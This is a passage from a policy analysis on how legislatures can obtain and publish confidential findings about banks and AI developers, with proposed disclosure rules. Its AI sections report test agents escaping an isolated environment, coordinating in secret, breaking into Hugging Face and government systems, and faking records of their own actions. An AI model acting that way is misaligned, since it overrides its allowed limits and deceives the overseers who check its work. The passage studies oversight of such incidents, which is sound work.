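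The Federal Reserve published whole examination documents within seven weeks, while the Subcommittee had kept Washington Mutual's 2004 examination report sealed. Both inquiries concerned failed banks, so fear of a bank run cannot explain the difference. An agency can waive its own confidentiality without negotiating with anyone, but a committee may have promised to protect what it received. The Federal Reserve also faced leaks and angry legislators, and may have preferred to publish the file with its own explanation.

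That explanation was not especially flattering, and Barr wrote in the Federal Reserve's (2023) cover letter that its supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". But he had taken office only in July 2022, and his review put some of the blame on lighter supervision introduced under his predecessors. An official who controls both the investigation and the choice of documents can emphasise other people's mistakes. Publishing whole letters limits this because readers can look for what the review left out, but they still cannot see letters the agency withheld.

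There were some outside checks. GAO, which had access to confidential supervisory information, published its own report on the same day at the request of the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also had to review Silicon Valley Bank's failure and publish a version of the review without confidential information. Its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the supervisory approach had not kept up with the bank's changing risks.

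The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures and Congressional Oversight* (2023) says that regulators can release some information more easily once a bank has failed, because it is no longer a going concern. But these releases don't show the public which weaknesses examiners are finding in banks that are still open. The report suggests publishing more aggregate data, such as how many Matters Requiring Attention are outstanding and for how long. A House bill, H.R. 3556, would have required regulators to publish more data of this kind, and a Senate bill, S. 2190, would have required them to review every large bank failure, but neither became law.

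A release about a failed bank could still frighten the customers of a similar one. First Republic, a California bank, failed on 1 May 2023, three days after the Federal Reserve published its review. The review probably made little difference, because First Republic was already close to failure. A week before it failed, it had announced that customers had withdrawn about $100 billion. The review might have done more damage if published in mid-March, when depositors were still deciding which banks to leave.

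Senator Hagerty has cited the FDIC's publication in February 2025 of its correspondence about digital assets, which involved banks that were still open. The agency published the letters shortly before a court deadline in a Freedom of Information Act suit. Its new leaders disagreed with the policy in the letters, so publication embarrassed their predecessors more than themselves. As with the partisan reports on Wells Fargo, the choice of what to release may have been partly political.

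### How much the cases show about harm

As far as anyone has shown, none of these releases caused a run on the bank it described. That is some comfort, but three of the banks had already failed when their files came out, and the three open banks were solvent and among the largest in the world. The cases do not include the most dangerous kind of release, which would be recent criticism of a weak bank that is still open and depends on nervous depositors.

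The nearest example is IndyMac, a California mortgage lender that the OTS supervised. On 26 June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter to its regulators warning that it might fail. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and the OTS closed the bank on 11 July, blaming the letter for the run. Schumer blamed the OTS for lax supervision, and the Treasury's inspector general later traced the failure to the bank's unsafe business strategy. Both explanations can be true, since a weak bank may survive longer if nobody draws attention to it. Schumer was not publishing examination findings, and quoting an examiner's doubts about the bank would probably have alarmed depositors more.

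The selection of cases also leaves out most refusals, which makes regulators seem more cooperative than they are. A committee that gets nothing from a regulator has no letters to quote, so failed requests like Senator Toomey's rarely lead to a published report.

The cases also cannot settle whether disclosure makes bankers and examiners less frank. Congressional investigations quoted the OCC's findings in 2012, 2013 and 2020, which might have made its examiners more guarded each time. But its supervision also changed for other reasons, including new rules after the financial crisis and Otting's appointment as Comptroller in 2017, so a comparison of its letters before and after each release would also need to include banks that Congress never investigated.

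## Which confidential findings about AI developers a legislature could obtain

The United States has no equivalent of the OCC for artificial intelligence. No federal agency keeps resident examiners at OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, or sends them supervisory letters. Outsiders' confidential findings are spread among a testing centre in the Commerce Department, law enforcement agencies, state offices, private evaluators and foreign governments, so a committee has to work out who holds a finding before it can ask for it.

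This became a practical problem in July 2026, when some AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of these agents, which are models that can carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. The agents also got into accounts on four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). By December, several legislatures and law enforcement agencies had asked OpenAI for an explanation.

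| Holder | What it has or will have | How it gets it | Congress's likeliest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Its own test results | Voluntary agreements | Letter or subpoena to the Commerce Department |
| Federal Trade Commission | Company documents on safety incidents | Compulsory demands | Committee request, with notice to the company |
| California and, from 2027, New York | Companies' reports on their own incidents | State law | Request to the state, or subpoena to the company |
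| Outside auditors and evaluators | Assessments, notes and drafts | Contract or invitation | Subpoena to the evaluator or the company |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own test results | Voluntary agreements | Subpoena for the company's copy |
| EU AI Office | Risk and incident reports | EU law | Subpoena for the company's copy |

### Where AI differs from banking in law

Courts have protected bank examiners' opinions for decades, but they have not established a similar privilege for people who test AI models. A government tester could still claim the general protection for an agency's internal deliberations. That claim would be stronger for a draft report, or an email about how worrying a result was, than for a final report the agency had already sent to the developer. Ginsburg protected reports that the OCC had sent to banks, but an AI agency would have to persuade a court that its exchanges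 with developers deserve the same treatment.

Most outside access to AI models is voluntary. A bank cannot turn an examiner away, but a developer whose test results are quoted in the Senate can decline to submit its next model. The worry about lost candour is therefore more serious for AI than for banking, because the developer may stop talking to the testers altogether. But outside testing gives developers expert help and some protection from political criticism, and few would want to be seen ending it just after a bad result.

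A legislature can compel a private evaluator to disclose its findings much more easily than it can compel a regulator, because the evaluator has none of an official's legal protections. A non-disclosure agreement with a developer does not excuse the evaluator from a congressional subpoena.

### The federal testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that let it test their models before and after release. It cannot require developers to hand over a model. Its files probably contain test results, test methods and records of its discussions with developers about what to fix.

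The Freedom of Information Act has an exemption specifically for bank examinations, but none for AI testing. CAISI would mostly have to rely on Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". A developer's technical documents easily fit this description, but a score from CAISI's own testing fits it less well because the government created it.

One way around this is a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and a company. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the laboratory can withhold commercially sensitive results from the public for up to five years. The government may also classify results about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

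A committee can still ask for CAISI's files, as it can for the OCC's. Classified results would be harder to use, because committee staff would need security clearances to read them and the committee could not simply quote them in a report the way Levin quoted the OCC's letters.

If the Commerce Secretary refused a subpoena, the Senate would face the same difficulties in court as it would with the Comptroller of the Currency. But Congress has more financial influence over CAISI than over the OCC, because CAISI depends on annual appropriations.

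The Senate Banking Committee has recently been willing to press the Commerce Department on another matter. On 3 December 2026, it questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's AI chips to China. It also approved a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December. WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports that nobody audibly dissented, although Lutnick is an ally of President Trump and a Republican chaired the committee. The subpoena was for testimony about chips, so it is only weak evidence that the committee would fight to obtain CAISI's test results.

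### Agencies that can demand documents

The FTC may soon have a much fuller file than CAISI's on the recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October it sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered the incidents as well as the companies' privacy policies and marketing. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency also plans to subpoena other organisations. These could include outside evaluators.

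A federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 57b-2, bars the FTC from publishing companies' confidential material but does not stop it from giving that material to a congressional committee. If a company has marked the material as confidential, the FTC must tell the company immediately that a committee has asked for it. Ashland and Exxon both sued the FTC over requests from Congress and lost, so OpenAI could expect to be told of a request but probably could not block it.

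CBS News also suggests that the FTC could compel the two companies to testify before Congress. This seems to be a mistake, since only Congress can do that. The FTC can take testimony for its own investigation, and a committee could then ask to see the transcript.

The FTC could reasonably ask a committee to wait, since the FTC's investigation is at a much earlier stage than the OCC's was at the time of the London Whale hearing. Publishing the companies' documents now might help the companies prepare their defence.

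State prosecutors are collecting evidence too. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigative subpoena to OpenAI on 1 October, and Iowa's attorney general is leading a group from 15 states that wants information about the Hugging Face attack, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. A committee could ask these offices for help, but subpoenaing OpenAI for the same documents would usually be simpler.

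### What developers report to the states

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (text reproduced in the legal database CounselStack).

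An incident report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. This is much less than a supervisory letter contains, and the developer writes the report itself. The office must review the report, but the law's reporting provisions do not require it to inspect the developer or issue a judgement.

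A committee that also had the developer's logs could still use such a report to check whether the developer had told California about an incident late or played it down, just as Levin checked JPMorgan Chase's loss figures.

The state also receives reports from company employees who raise safety concerns, and summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must submit these assessments every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, though the legislative digest in the copy of SB 53 published by the law firm Sidley shows that the state gets only a summary. These summaries may still be the most interesting part of the file, because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

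Under SB 53, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services "may transmit" incident reports and employee reports to the state Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also reads this as permission to share the reports. The law therefore clearly allows a California committee to receive them, but does not require either office to hand them over.

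The list of what the office may pass on omits the summaries of internal risk, and the office must restrict access to reports about internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". The wording allows a developer to argue that the Legislature meant to keep these documents from itself. That would be unusual for a legislature, and the wording also allows a committee to reply that the omission leaves its ordinary subpoena power intact.

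Members of the public cannot get the incident reports, employee reports or internal-use assessments under the California Public Records Act. The reporting provisions do not require the Legislature to keep secret any report it receives. A separate open-records law, with its own exemptions, covers the Legislature, so a developer would need to check what protection its report had after leaving the Office of Emergency Services.

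California may never receive reports of some incidents. The office can designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer can then comply with that instead of the state's reporting rules. The federal standard need not require a report to California. If it doesn't, state legislators would have to ask the federal government or the company for the information.

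From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the Legislature an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. This resembles the proposal to publish totals of Matters Requiring Attention without naming banks. But only a few companies train these models, so readers may be able to guess which company an entry describes, especially after a well-known incident like the Hugging Face attack.

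New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, so the state had no incident reports under the act in December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Each report must contain the same four items as in California, according to the requirements quoted by the insurance publisher IRMI.

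The reports will go to the New York Department of Financial Services, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The department also supervises banks, which included Signature Bank, so its staff are used to keeping examination files secret. Some may expect the same secrecy for AI developers' files. Fees from developers will fund the new AI office, so the legislature will have limited influence over its budget, just as Congress has limited influence over the OCC's.

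The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says the act "expands access to critical safety incident reports" compared with California's law. The new office will also publish an annual report on AI safety. But the final act left out the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, so New York will not automatically collect auditors' findings.

Illinois has taken up audits of AI developers in SB 315. How much an audit law helps a legislature depends largely on who receives the full report. A committee can ask the state for the report if the state has it, but if the state receives only a summary, the committee will have to ask the company or the auditor for the rest.

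### Auditors under the White House accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' commitments at length. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors will receive the results. The commitments contain no confidentiality term and do not require anyone to send an auditor's report to the government.

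Secrecy will therefore depend mostly on each company's contract with its auditor. A strict contract can stop the auditor from volunteering anything to a senator, but it cannot defeat a subpoena. A committee could subpoena the auditor, the company or the directors who received the report, and no regulator would claim to own the document.

An AI developer's best defence against having to give Congress an audit report might be to have its lawyers hire the auditor, then claim attorney-client privilege over the report. Congress does not consider itself bound by that privilege, but a committee may hesitate to override it. Wells Fargo's misuse of the privilege would give the committee reason to examine such a claim closely.

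Audit reports may also be hard to compare. The accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A committee that obtained reports on two companies might not know whether one was safer or had hired a more lenient auditor. Bank examiners have the same problem to some extent, but the OCC can at least send similar teams to each bank.

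The accord also says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, a company that has had one report published could choose a narrower audit the next year.

### Evaluators who work inside a company

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profit organisations that study AI risks, spend six days at the company. METR published their assessment on 26 August and said it had accepted no payment from OpenAI for it. The assessment is probably the closest thing to an examiner's report that outsiders have written about the attack.

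According to MeriTalk's summary of the findings, more than 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work independently found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI's scoring system worked. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents successfully faked some records of their own actions, although METR described this as small-scale.

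The assessment left out much that a committee would want to know. It mainly covered 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. It did not establish when OpenAI's staff found out, and the researchers did not review how the company investigated the attack. A supervisory letter can have similar gaps, but bank examiners can go back and ask for more records.

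A committee could subpoena METR and Redwood for their notes, their drafts and any messages in which OpenAI asked for changes. These would help the committee judge whether the published assessment was softer than the researchers' private views. But it would still have to get most of the raw evidence from OpenAI. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, described the visit as "six days of supervised access", and visitors who read logs on a company's premises may leave with little more than their notes.

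An evaluator who stays for months would learn more and be more useful to a committee, but the company would also have more reason to control what the evaluator wrote down or took away. Evaluators also need companies to invite them back, so many would want a friendly subpoena before giving a committee anything confidential.

### British and European bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers. It publishes some of its results and shares others with developers privately. A select committee of the House of Commons can ask for the private results but cannot order a government department to produce its papers. That takes a vote of the whole House, which a government with a majority can usually defeat.

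The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from them, evaluate their models and fine them. Article 78 of the act requires officials to protect confidential information and trade secrets. The European Parliament can set up a committee of inquiry, but it cannot punish a company that refuses to answer.

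Congress cannot compel a foreign government to hand over its files, but it can subpoena an American company for its copies. In February 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed large technology companies for their communications with foreign governments about policing online speech. Its staff later published some of the European Commission's non-public material. A British or European official who sends a developer a confidential finding should therefore expect that Congress might read it, and may put less in writing.

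### Senator Hawley's investigation

On 9 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman a six-page letter about the Hugging Face attack. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported it the next morning. Hawley chaired the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, which has the same parent committee as the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

The letter had 16 questions and a 1 October deadline for answers and documents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley asked why OpenAI had continued testing after seeing signs of "rogue AI activity". He also asked about every earlier incident in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems, as Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports.

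Hawley relied heavily on METR's assessment but complained about its limits. The researchers could not query the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, and he said OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about it. He therefore knew from the published assessment which documents to ask for. He also claimed that OpenAI had known about the agents' behaviour and let the tests continue. He will need the company's internal records to prove that, because METR did not determine when OpenAI learned of the behaviour.

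OpenAI replied that it had already conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The reply does not address Hawley's complaint about redactions. On the same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. If OpenAI agreed, Congress could also request that information from the agencies.

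It is unclear whether OpenAI met Hawley's deadline. House members had earlier asked it for incident logs by 24 August, and it provided some of them on 31 August. This was more than the law required, because Casar, who was pressing for the logs, belonged to the minority party and could not issue a subpoena. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, nevertheless took the late and partial response as a sign that OpenAI was unlikely to comply with Hawley's request either.

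Hawley's letter was also only a request. Unlike the chair of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, he would normally have needed the senior minority member's consent or a vote to issue a subpoena. Members of both parties were worried about the attack, so he might well have got that approval.

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will hold subpoena power from 3 January 2027. Hawley will then lose his chairmanship. His successor could drop the investigation, continue it or move it to the Permanent Subcommittee. Casar will be in the majority, but he will need a chair's support or a committee vote to compel anything.

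### Hearings in New York and Australia

City legislatures can also investigate AI developers. Senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath before the New York City Council on 5 October. Meta had agreed to attend, but the other three came only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after the city subpoenaed SpaceX. The threat of a subpoena evidently works on companies that care about their reputation with the council, but others may wait to see whether the city goes to court.

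The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, was frustrated by the answers she did get and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Perhaps nobody can, but without internal documents, legislators at a hearing can't easily tell an honest "we don't know" from an evasive one. Levin's staff, by contrast, had the bank's internal records before their witnesses testified.

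Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had breached several government websites in June. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee on AI had called the chief executives of both companies to appear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined. An Australian committee can summon people in Australia, but it has no practical way to compel an executive in California to appear.

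OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) argues that Altman's appearance would have attracted much more coverage. But Kwon was senior enough to answer for the company, and he made some useful admissions. OpenAI had learned in August that an agent had obtained non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it sent an email to a publicly available address.

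Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The committee therefore depended on OpenAI even to know there was anything to investigate. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches in Australia. This is reassuring if the search was thorough, but the committee would have needed Anthropic's logs to check that.

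On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages from the government's files in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, about four weeks before OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency then took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

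As in the London Whale case, the official file showed that both the company and the government had been slow. But its information about OpenAI was limited to what the company had chosen to tell Australia. The government is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Mandatory reporting would give parliament more official records to request, though companies would still write the initial reports.

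## Writing disclosure rules for AI inspection findings

If inspectors produce official records about AI developers, someone has to decide how a legislature may read and publish them. The rules could go into an inspection statute, which can bind courts and companies, or into an agreement between an inspector and a committee, which binds only those two. Bank examination is the obvious template, but a leaked AI finding can do a different kind of harm from a leaked bank finding. Advice below that does not name a bill or an organisation is original to this discussion and untried.

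### How the harms differ

A leaked bank rating may start a run, but that danger passes once the bank has raised capital or replaced its managers. After that, the rating is useful mainly to historians and to lawyers representing shareholders.

A leaked AI finding can be directly useful to an attacker. It might describe an unpatched weakness in the developer's systems, or show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon and list the questions that produced the help. It might also reveal how to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

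The harm may continue after the company fixes the problem. If a thief used a security flaw to copy a model's weights, the thief still has the copy after the developer fixes the flaw. A prompt that gets one model to give dangerous instructions may also work on a competitor's model, or on an older one that people have already downloaded.

A developer's consent is not enough to make publishing inspection findings safe. If the findings help someone steal a model, the theft can hurt people who have never dealt with the developer. A bank run, by contrast, mainly hurts the bank, its shareholders and its uninsured depositors, though it can spread.

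AI findings are in one respect safer to publish than bank findings, because an AI developer has no depositors who could withdraw their money overnight. A poor overall rating might drive away customers or lower the developer's share price, but the developer would usually have time to respond. An AI law could reasonably make the rating public and apply its strictest secrecy rules only to technical details.

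### A drafted model from banking

In December 2022 Senator Pat Toomey introduced S. 5300, the *Financial Regulators Transparency Act of 2022*, six months after the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City refused his request for information. Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republicans Cynthia Lummis and Thom Tillis co-sponsored the bill.

The bill would have given confidential supervisory information from the regional Federal Reserve Banks to the chair and senior minority member of six banking committees and subcommittees. A Reserve Bank could not have cited confidentiality or a common-law privilege to refuse them. Other members would have gained access to much of what the Reserve Banks hold, but the Senate Banking Committee's *Summary of Financial Regulators Transparency Act* notes that the Reserve Banks could still have withheld supervisory information from them. The bill did not cover the OCC's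 examination files.

In return, the recipients would have had to keep supervisory material on a "committee confidential basis". The bill defines this as not disclosing the material publicly, "in whole or in part or by way of summary", unless the chair and senior minority member of the relevant committee agree.

Toomey introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended. It went to the Judiciary Committee, and ProPublica's *Financial Regulators Transparency Act of 2022* lists no later action. Tillis and Warren introduced a new version, the *Financial Regulators Transparency Act of 2023*, in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It kept the same confidentiality terms. Senator Warren's office (2023) announced nine sponsors, including Ted Cruz and Bill Hagerty. That bill also went to the Judiciary Committee, and the bill tracker CongressDocket shows no further progress, so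 the terms are untested, though well drafted in places.

### Who may ask

Under S. 5300, the senior minority member could have asked for documents without the chair's help, which would have solved Toomey's problem. An administration's own party has little reason to look for its inspectors' mistakes, so minority access is useful. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but the list would have only about a dozen people.

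The list left out the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. An AI law could easily make the same omission, because several committees can claim jurisdiction over AI. Two House bills from the summer of 2026 show the problem.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers and let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model in an emergency. The Secretary would have three days to send the order to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Judiciary Committees of both chambers.

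Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would make developers report dangerous incidents and capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days. The Secretary would then inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if the risk was imminent or ongoing. Of the ten, only the two minority leaders are guaranteed to come from the minority party. Neither bill's list includes the Subcommittee or its parent committee.

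Both bills went to committee soon after they were introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* and PolicySoup's *H.R. 9477*. They will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in January 2027, but a drafter can still borrow from them.

A better list would include the chair and senior minority member of each committee that oversees AI, and of each chamber's main investigative committee. The law should also state that the list does not limit any other committee's ordinary powers.

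A committee also has to know that a finding exists before it can ask for it. The inspector could send the committee an index of its letters twice a year, with dates and general subjects. Read literally, the 30-day deadline for informing Congress in Moran's bill covers only developers' supplemental reports, so the bill sets no deadline for telling Congress about an initial report of a less urgent risk.

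Hagerty wants banks to have the right to show members of Congress their inspectors' letters in confidence. The same right would help an AI developer that thought its inspector was being unfair. It should not cover instructions for building a weapon or breaking into someone else's systems, because a leak would harm other people rather than the developer.

### Who consents to publication

S. 5300 requires two signatures, which guards against one-sided quotation. That was a reasonable worry about the House staff's report on Wells Fargo. Levin and McCain could probably have met the requirement, since their staffs worked together.

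But it also gives each signatory a veto. A senior minority member from the President's party could protect the President's inspectors by refusing to sign. Because the rule also covers summaries, the chair could not tell the public what the letter was about.

One solution is to normally require the two signatures but let the full committee vote if either person refuses. The person refusing would have ten days to explain why in writing. This procedure should not cover technical details that could help an attacker, because a majority of the committee could be as careless with them as its chair.

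Developers will also want a say in what inspectors publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

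AI developers have a fair concern about trade secrets. But the details a rival wants can also be the ones an outsider needs to judge a risk, so developers should be able to object to publication but not forbid it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could redact its public assessment report only as far as reasonably necessary to protect such things as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It would have to describe and justify what it removed. The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask a Commerce Department official to review a redaction, and the official would have 30 days to decide whether it was proper. The bill doesn't give congressional committees the same right, and adding it would be a simple improvement.

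Readers also need to know when something has been left out. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

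The evaluator Apollo Research has obtained better terms for a four-month project inside OpenAI. According to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is allowed to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. A statute should give every inspector that right.

### Reading rooms or copies

Under S. 5300, the committee's chief clerk would have kept supervisory documents in a safe with a combination lock. Nobody would have been allowed to copy them or take them out of the committee, and readers' notes would have gone into the safe too. The two parties' staff directors would have decided which staff needed access.

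These precautions make leaks less likely, but they also slow investigations. Comparing the London Whale documents would have been very difficult if staff had to keep them in a safe and take notes by hand. An AI investigation may involve even more material, including agents' messages and files, which staff would need to search on a computer with no outside connection.

Dividing the file seems sensible. The committee can have copies of ordinary criticism, each marked so that the clerk can trace a leak. Details that would help an attacker can stay in a reading room at the inspector's office, where staff with the right expertise can study them.

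The handling rules in S. 5300 apply only to documents that members request through the bill's procedure. They would not cover the same document if a committee subpoenaed it. An AI statute's protections should apply to a document however a committee obtains it.

A reading room is also useful only if there are records to put in it. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict note-taking by the auditors who check whether they follow their own safety policies, and require those auditors to read documents on the premises. An auditor working under these limits may have few records to give a committee. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring developers and the licensed assessors to keep unredacted assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years.

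### Notice to the developer and time for repairs

The confidentiality provisions of S. 5300 do not require anyone to tell a bank that a committee has asked for its file. Advance notice can help a company prepare witnesses or lobby the committee, and a dishonest company might destroy records. But a developer who is notified may also see a danger that committee staff would miss, such as a harmless-looking sentence that identifies a vulnerable system.

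The best time to notify the developer is usually after the committee has the file and before it publishes anything. Ten working days should be enough for the developer to point out errors and dangerous details. Other companies also need notice if a flaw affects software they use. The committee should be able to shorten the period if people are in danger and need a public warning.

A committee should normally wait until the developer has fixed a security flaw before publishing it. But if the wait has no limit, the developer could avoid publication by leaving the flaw unfixed. Security researchers often give a software maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish. A committee could set a similar deadline. If the developer missed it, the committee should publish that a serious flaw remained open, without explaining how to exploit it.

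The inspector, not the developer, should decide when a repair is complete. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI may have been right, but a committee relying on its word would be taking a risk.

The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about an assessor's recommendations, and 30 days to publish the redacted assessment. A developer could therefore publish the assessment before fixing the problems it describes, so the power to redact cybersecurity details is essential.

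A dangerous capability is harder to deal with than a flaw. The developer may train the model to refuse certain questions, but someone who steals the weights may be able to undo that training. A fixed delay before disclosure therefore makes little sense. An expert could instead review the secret findings every year and release what had become harmless.

### A clause preventing waiver

*Murphy* and *Rockwell* leave open whether showing a document to Congress waives its protection in private lawsuits. A statute can settle the question, but an agreement between an inspector and a committee cannot, because it does not bind the people suing.

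The AI Incident Reporting Act provides that submitting information to the Commerce Department is "not a waiver of any applicable privilege or legal protection". This is a useful start, but it does not clearly apply when the department then gives the information to Congress. The confidentiality provisions of S. 5300 have no waiver clause.

A fuller clause would provide that giving a finding to a committee does not waive any protection, and that publishing one passage does not waive it for the rest. The clause should protect the document but not the facts in it, so that someone harmed by a model can still use the developer's logs to prove what happened.

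Moran's bill goes much further. It would bar anyone from using a developer's report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and bar governments from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. It makes exceptions, including for preventing danger and for evidence from independent sources. Developers might report more openly under these rules, but an inspectorate that could not act on most of what it learned would be weak. The waiver clause is worth copying without the ban on enforcement.

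### Penalties for leaks

S. 5300 relies on the congressional ethics committees for enforcement. A member or staffer who disclosed supervisory material without both signatures could be referred to them. Referral is a mild penalty, and members may be reluctant to punish a colleague for a popular leak.

Criminal penalties would frighten staff more, but the Speech or Debate Clause would still protect a senator who read a finding aloud at a hearing. Criminal penalties would also let the Justice Department investigate the people investigating the administration. For most leaks, the threat of losing access to the reading room and then one's job is probably better. Congress could reserve prosecution for someone who knowingly gives an outsider the means to steal a model or build a weapon.

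Penalties for leaks should not apply to an inspector who takes a concern to a committee with authority over the subject. Otherwise an inspectorate could use the law on leaks to silence its staff.

### Frank developers and inspectors' mistakes

An inspector needs a developer's engineers to volunteer problems, such as a test they have not run or a safeguard they do not trust. The engineers may be less frank if they expect a committee to quote them.

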